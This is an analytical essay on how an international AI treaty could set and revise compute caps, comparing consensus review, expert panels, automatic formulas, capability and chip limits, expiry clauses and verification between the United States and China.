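1. A technical body, led by a Director-General, can change the thresholds, but each member of an Executive Council can veto the change. The council starts with two members, the United States and China.
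2. If waiting would be dangerous, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately. The change lasts 30 days and then needs the council's approval.
3. The council can amend any article by consensus, and the amendment takes effect without ratification by the other parties.
4. The council calls a review conference of all parties every three years, an interval that Scher and colleagues say may prove too long.

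They argue that requiring consensus in the council protects the limits from short-term pressure to loosen them. But it also lets either government block tighter limits. A change made under the emergency power expires after a month unless it is approved, whereas under tacit acceptance a change takes effect unless a government objects.

The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, to slow the progress that makes its thresholds outdated. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times more efficient each year. Without the restrictions, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third the size of the previous year's, and eventually home computers. A research ban is much more intrusive than a review clause and may not stop every discovery, so the technical body would also test new models to see whether the thresholds still made sense.

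In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips and their users that would block training above a compute threshold. They expect any fixed threshold to go out of date, so they want a panel of experts to revise it regularly and regulators to be able to act quickly on the panel's advice. The panel would lower the threshold when a model reached a given score on broad capability tests with less compute than before.

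In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause in AI development with no FLOP figure at its centre. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, explain in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run an existing model but are impractical for training a new one. The pause would last about ten years, according to *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Nautilus' interview with Fithian and Holliday. Someone would still have to decide which designs count as inference-only and which models they may run, so this treaty would have lists to update even without a FLOP figure.

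Two more proposals concern how a limit ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under this plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a compute cap that expires after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not accept any, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end.

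### Numbers that somebody has to change

A treaty can set a limit as a fixed value, which stays the same until someone decides to change it, or as a value that adjusts by a rule. Fixed values are simpler, and most of the treaties in earlier sections use them.

The most familiar way to change a treaty limit is a scheduled review by consensus. The best precedent is the 1996 review of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, where even Russia's neighbours preferred a new limit to an open violation. A compute cap creates the opposite incentive. Better algorithms make more capable models possible under the same cap every month, so a government that wants those models can get them by refusing to agree to a new cap.

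Governments could instead let a technical body change the limit unless they object, much as the European Commission can with its AI threshold. This removes the need for a conference, and the body can employ people who follow the research. But the body may not use its power, just as the IAEA has not revised its significant quantities. An AI body that cut a cap tenfold could make a company's planned training run worthless, so its director would face far more lobbying than the IAEA's director has over the significant quantity for plutonium.

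Tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent, has worked even in shipping, where a lot of money is at stake. However, a change to shipping's safety rules does not bind a government that objects to it. If the United States or China could exempt itself from a lower compute cap, the other would have no reason to keep to it. An AI treaty would therefore need a version in which either country can block a change by objecting, and an accepted change binds everyone. This version would in practice be close to the ordinary procedure in the MIRI draft. Its main advantage over consensus is that a government has to object openly to block a change, and cannot just let a meeting run out of time.

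### Numbers that change themselves

If a cap starts at C₀ and the parties expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall by a factor of g each year, they can write the whole future of the cap into the treaty:

cap after t years = C₀ / gᵗ

The closest precedents for setting future caps by formula are the timetables for phasing out CFCs and for cutting the sulphur in ship fuel. A formula helps developers plan because they can look up the cap for any future date. It is also a rough substitute for a limit on "effective compute", meaning training compute adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than plain training compute, but much harder to measure. Using a formula avoids that measurement but requires assuming a rate of algorithmic progress, g, and the effect of any error in g grows every year.

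Another self-adjusting rule ties the limit to the current frontier, for example by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. This works for a reporting trigger, because it keeps the number of covered models steady, but it makes little sense for a cap. Suppose the largest run is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which puts the cap at 5 × 10²⁵. If everyone obeys, no larger run takes place and the cap never moves, however much algorithms improve. If a country outside the treaty then trains a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the cap rises tenfold for everyone. The battleship limit in the second London naval treaty rose in much the same way in 1938.

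### Limits on something other than training compute

#### Capabilities

Some people who would be subject to a limit would rather base it on what a model can do. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei considered two ways to slow the most powerful models: limiting the compute companies use to develop new capabilities, or forbidding them to train and deploy models beyond a given capability without adequate safeguards. He prefers the second, with an agency setting the thresholds. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a narrower test based on how far AI has automated AI research. If pacing AI development becomes necessary, they want governments to identify when that automation becomes dangerous and then encourage companies to move resources to safer work.

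The 8-gram rule for landmines is a good precedent because it regulates a mine's signal rather than its material. Similarly, a rule against models that can copy themselves to other computers without help would cover such a model however little compute it took to train.

But nobody can test a model before it exists. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer a capability limit, but they chose a compute limit because no one can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for known dangers cannot reveal unknown ones.

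The tests themselves may also be hard to compare. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed an adjustable ceiling on how far AI may surpass people, which would rise as safety methods improve. Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−ln P / n)

A model's perplexity on a passage is P^(−1/n), where P is the probability the model gives to the whole passage and n is the number of pieces into which it divides the passage. A lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. One likely reason is that their models divide text into different numbers of pieces. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with an ln P of −2,500. If one divides the passage into 1,000 pieces and the other into 1,250, their perplexities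 are about 12 and 7. A treaty could solve this by requiring one method and one secret test passage. It would be harder to show that a given score marks the point where a model becomes dangerous.

Capability tests are probably more useful for setting the compute cap than for replacing it, which is how Al Ramiah and colleagues would use them.

#### Chips

A limit on hardware has strong practical advantages. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm. Fithian told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A project that size is hard to disguise. American controls on AI chips are a partial precedent, although Nvidia kept designing products to fit just below the controls' thresholds.

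Better algorithms eventually weaken a hardware limit too, as Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge in Mint when they say that violations could become easier to hide. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. A cluster of that size can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes two years, which is slow enough to discourage most people. If efficiency improved threefold a year despite the research ban, the same capability would need only 3.7 × 10²² FLOP by the first review conference, and the cluster could finish in about four weeks. To keep the time at two years, the parties would have to cut the unmonitored limit from sixteen chips to less than one.

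#### Developers

The parties could also restrict who may train advanced models. Scher and colleagues suggest that a single AI project under international monitoring might be one condition for lifting their restrictions, and Finke considers a version in which everyone outside the project stays under the cap. The project's managers could then adjust its pace without a treaty amendment. Finke mainly doubts whether states would create an organisation that might become more powerful than some of them. If the treaty required a particular country to join the project before the limits could change, that country could also delay the change for everyone else by not joining.

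### Should the limit expire?

An expiry date forces governments to negotiate, and sometimes they succeed. The coffee-exporting countries redrew their quotas three times this way. New START, however, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

Finke rates a fixed time limit highly for precedent and ease of verification but poorly for accuracy, because the date does not depend on whether AI has become safer. Developers who expect the cap to end can also prepare by buying chips and designing large training runs. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that compute left unused under an agreement could cause very fast progress afterwards. In the paper's model of a laboratory that pauses for a year while compute keeps growing, an immediate pause adds 0.028 to the total risk during the wait and removes 0.201 later. A pause that begins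 after about month 13 does more harm than good. The benefit of an immediate pause assumes that risk rises in proportion to the speed of progress. If risk rises faster, the rush to catch up could make an early pause harmful too.

Finke's two-year extension gives governments more time to agree but does not remove the incentive to wait. The extension also needs agreement, so a government that wants the cap to end can probably let it expire by rejecting both the proposed conditions and the extra time.

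### Four clauses over five years

A simple example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose governments fear one capability, and a developer needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach it on the day the treaty takes effect. They set the cap at that figure. They expect the compute needed to fall threefold a year, the lowest of the usual estimates, because an enforced cap would probably slow progress. After five years, the capability would then take 10²⁵/3⁵ = 4.1 × 10²² FLOP. The parties could choose one of these clauses:

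- **Five-year consensus review.** The cap stays at 10²⁵ until the conference.
- **Yearly expert adjustment.** A panel measures efficiency on each anniversary and resets the cap. The new number takes effect six months later, as adjustments to the Montreal Protocol normally do.
- **Automatic formula.** The cap falls steadily by a factor of three each year.
- **Formula with yearly correction.** The cap falls by the same formula, but always starting from the panel's latest measurement in force.

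The table shows how far each cap is from the right value exactly five years after the start, before any decision made that day takes effect. It assumes the panel measures correctly.

| Clause | Compute needed falls 3-fold a year, as expected | Falls 6-fold | Falls 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year consensus review | 243 times too high | 7,776 times too high | 7.6 times too high |
| Yearly expert adjustment | 3 times too high | 6 times too high | 1.5 times too high |
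| Automatic formula | Correct | 32 times too high | 32 times too low |
| Formula with yearly correction | Correct | 2 times too high | 2 times too low |

The five-year review does worst in every column except the last, where the formula is stricter than it should be. A successful conference would correct the cap, but if the amendment took two years to enter into force, the old cap would be 2,187 times too high by then. The formula keeps the cap exactly right if it assumes the correct rate of progress, but does poorly if progress is faster or slower. If progress is slow, a cap that is 32 times too low forbids a lot of harmless work, and governments would be tempted to ignore it.

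The yearly adjustment does well because the panel responds to what has happened, but it depends on accurate measurement. If the panel reported a threefold fall every year when the true fall was sixfold, the cap after five years would be 96 times too high.

The ranking changes if one government blocks every adjustment, because the yearly clause then leaves the cap at 10²⁵, just as the five-year review does. A formula needs no vote, so the combined clause would fall back on the formula's result, shown in the third row of the table. That is a good reason to prefer the combination, even if governments doubt that the panel will always prevail.

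### Who would measure efficiency?

Outsiders can barely estimate efficiency today because many developers publish neither their compute nor their methods. The MIRI draft treaty would require a developer that wanted to train above 10²² FLOP to show the technical body its code and data, and to hand over copies of the model on request. The body could then compare models directly. For example, if a model trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP matched the test scores of a year-old model trained with 10²⁴, efficiency on those tests would have improved at least fivefold.

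The panel's estimate of efficiency would be a minimum, because somebody might know a better method and keep it secret. A cap that falls when efficiency rises gives every developer a reason to hide discoveries, since announcing one lowers the developer's own limit too. The draft makes the problem slightly worse by allowing only approved techniques in the runs that inspectors see. Inspectors would learn how good those techniques are, but a laboratory that had secretly found a better one would avoid using it there. Scher and colleagues rely on whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and intelligence agencies to find what inspectors miss. These might reveal a large secret programme, but I doubt they would produce a figure precise enough for a formula. The panel would do better to publish a range of estimates and set the cap from the faster end.

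### Would a lower cap outlaw existing models and chips?

A cap on training does not by itself ban the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above the limit in their draft by mid-2025. Since anyone can download many of these, the draft does not try to recall them and only restricts large modifications. If the limit were later lowered, the new limit could also apply only to new training. That would be fair to people who obeyed the old limit, but it would also protect the companies that trained the biggest models before the change. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that such developers could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them.

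This approach fails if the parties lower the cap because an existing model has turned out to be dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would then have to monitor how people use chips as well as how they train models, and supervise even small clusters that could run the dangerous model. The paper suggests that this may be prohibitively difficult.

Chips are harder to exempt, since an old chip can train a new model. If the parties cut the MIRI cluster limit from sixteen H100s to about five, anyone with an ordinary eight-chip server would need to register it and move it to a monitored site. The draft gives owners 120 days to do this in the first round. It also notes that the American government would have to pay compensation if it took the chips by eminent domain. Each later cut would require another search for owners, most of them smaller and less likely to know about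 the treaty. The parties could change the training cap every year, but inspectors probably couldn't keep up with yearly changes to the hardware limit.

### Would the United States and China accept it?

Governments would not agree to such a treaty at present. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed the risks and said the US had to keep improving its AI to stay ahead of China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Holliday told Nautilus that political willingness may be the hardest part of the chip proposal, but he thought a serious cyberattack could change it quickly.

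Even if both governments wanted a cap, they might still refuse to let an international body change it. The MIRI draft therefore gives each of them a veto, which makes the body acceptable but weak. Finke similarly would have the new organisation propose conditions and the parties decide, because some will fear AI more than others. He also suggests that a subset of the parties could decide if unanimity looks unlikely, but if that subset left out one of the two leading countries, its decision would not bind the country whose compliance mattered most.

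Each government may find a formula easier to accept than a powerful body, because it would know its future obligations when it signed and would not have to trust a Director-General whom the other had helped to choose. The treaty could limit the panel's yearly correction of the cap to a factor of three unless the council approved a larger one. This would reduce the damage a biased panel could do, but it would also slow the response to an unexpectedly large breakthrough.

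Inspection is probably a bigger obstacle than voting. Under a common compute cap, better algorithms become the main source of advantage. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If a country had a seven-month lead in algorithms alone and efficiency improved threefold a year, the lead would be equivalent to having almost twice the rival's compute (3^(7/12) ≈ 1.9). Yet under the MIRI draft, inspectors from each country would check the other's training code. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information. Fist and colleagues recommend developing better verification technology now, so that countries that distrust each other can base an agreement on it. Ideally, the technology would let a developer prove how much compute it had used without revealing how the compute was used.

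Each government would also want to know that it could respond if the other cheated. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that the stock of compute keeps growing even when both sides obey a pause, so a country that secretly began training a better model in the fifth year could finish sooner than if it had begun in the first. The cap may still be right, but the other side would have less warning, so a review would have to consider growth in the number of chips as well as in efficiency.

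### Does easy revision weaken the commitment?

If a government can expect a looser cap next year, it has less reason to turn away a company that wants to build a huge data centre. The ozone treaty avoided this problem because governments expected its limits only to tighten. An AI treaty could create the same expectation by letting the technical body or the formula lower the cap, but requiring the parties' consent to raise it. The MIRI draft partly does this, since the Director-General's emergency power applies only when inaction would be a security risk.

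States may refuse to join a treaty with a one-way rule, or leave when the rule becomes too strict. As the parties learn more, they may find that models near the cap are harmless, and they need a way to raise it without withdrawing. Older treaties offer little help with this. Finke reviewed the terms of several, including the Washington, ABM and ozone treaties, and found none that specified what would have to happen for its restrictions to end altogether. They mostly describe how a dissatisfied country can leave.

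The length of notice before withdrawal matters for the same reason. Finke recommends four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Scher and colleagues require twelve months, and a departing country would have to give up or disable its large clusters before leaving. This makes the commitment much stronger, but a cautious government might not sign a treaty that it could leave only by surrendering its chips.

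Whatever the notice period, the parties should be slow to accept evidence for raising the cap. Finke describes a test of one developer's safeguards in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a technical body had raised the cap after the first result, it would have had to ask for a lower one within a week, and some companies might already have started training under the higher cap.
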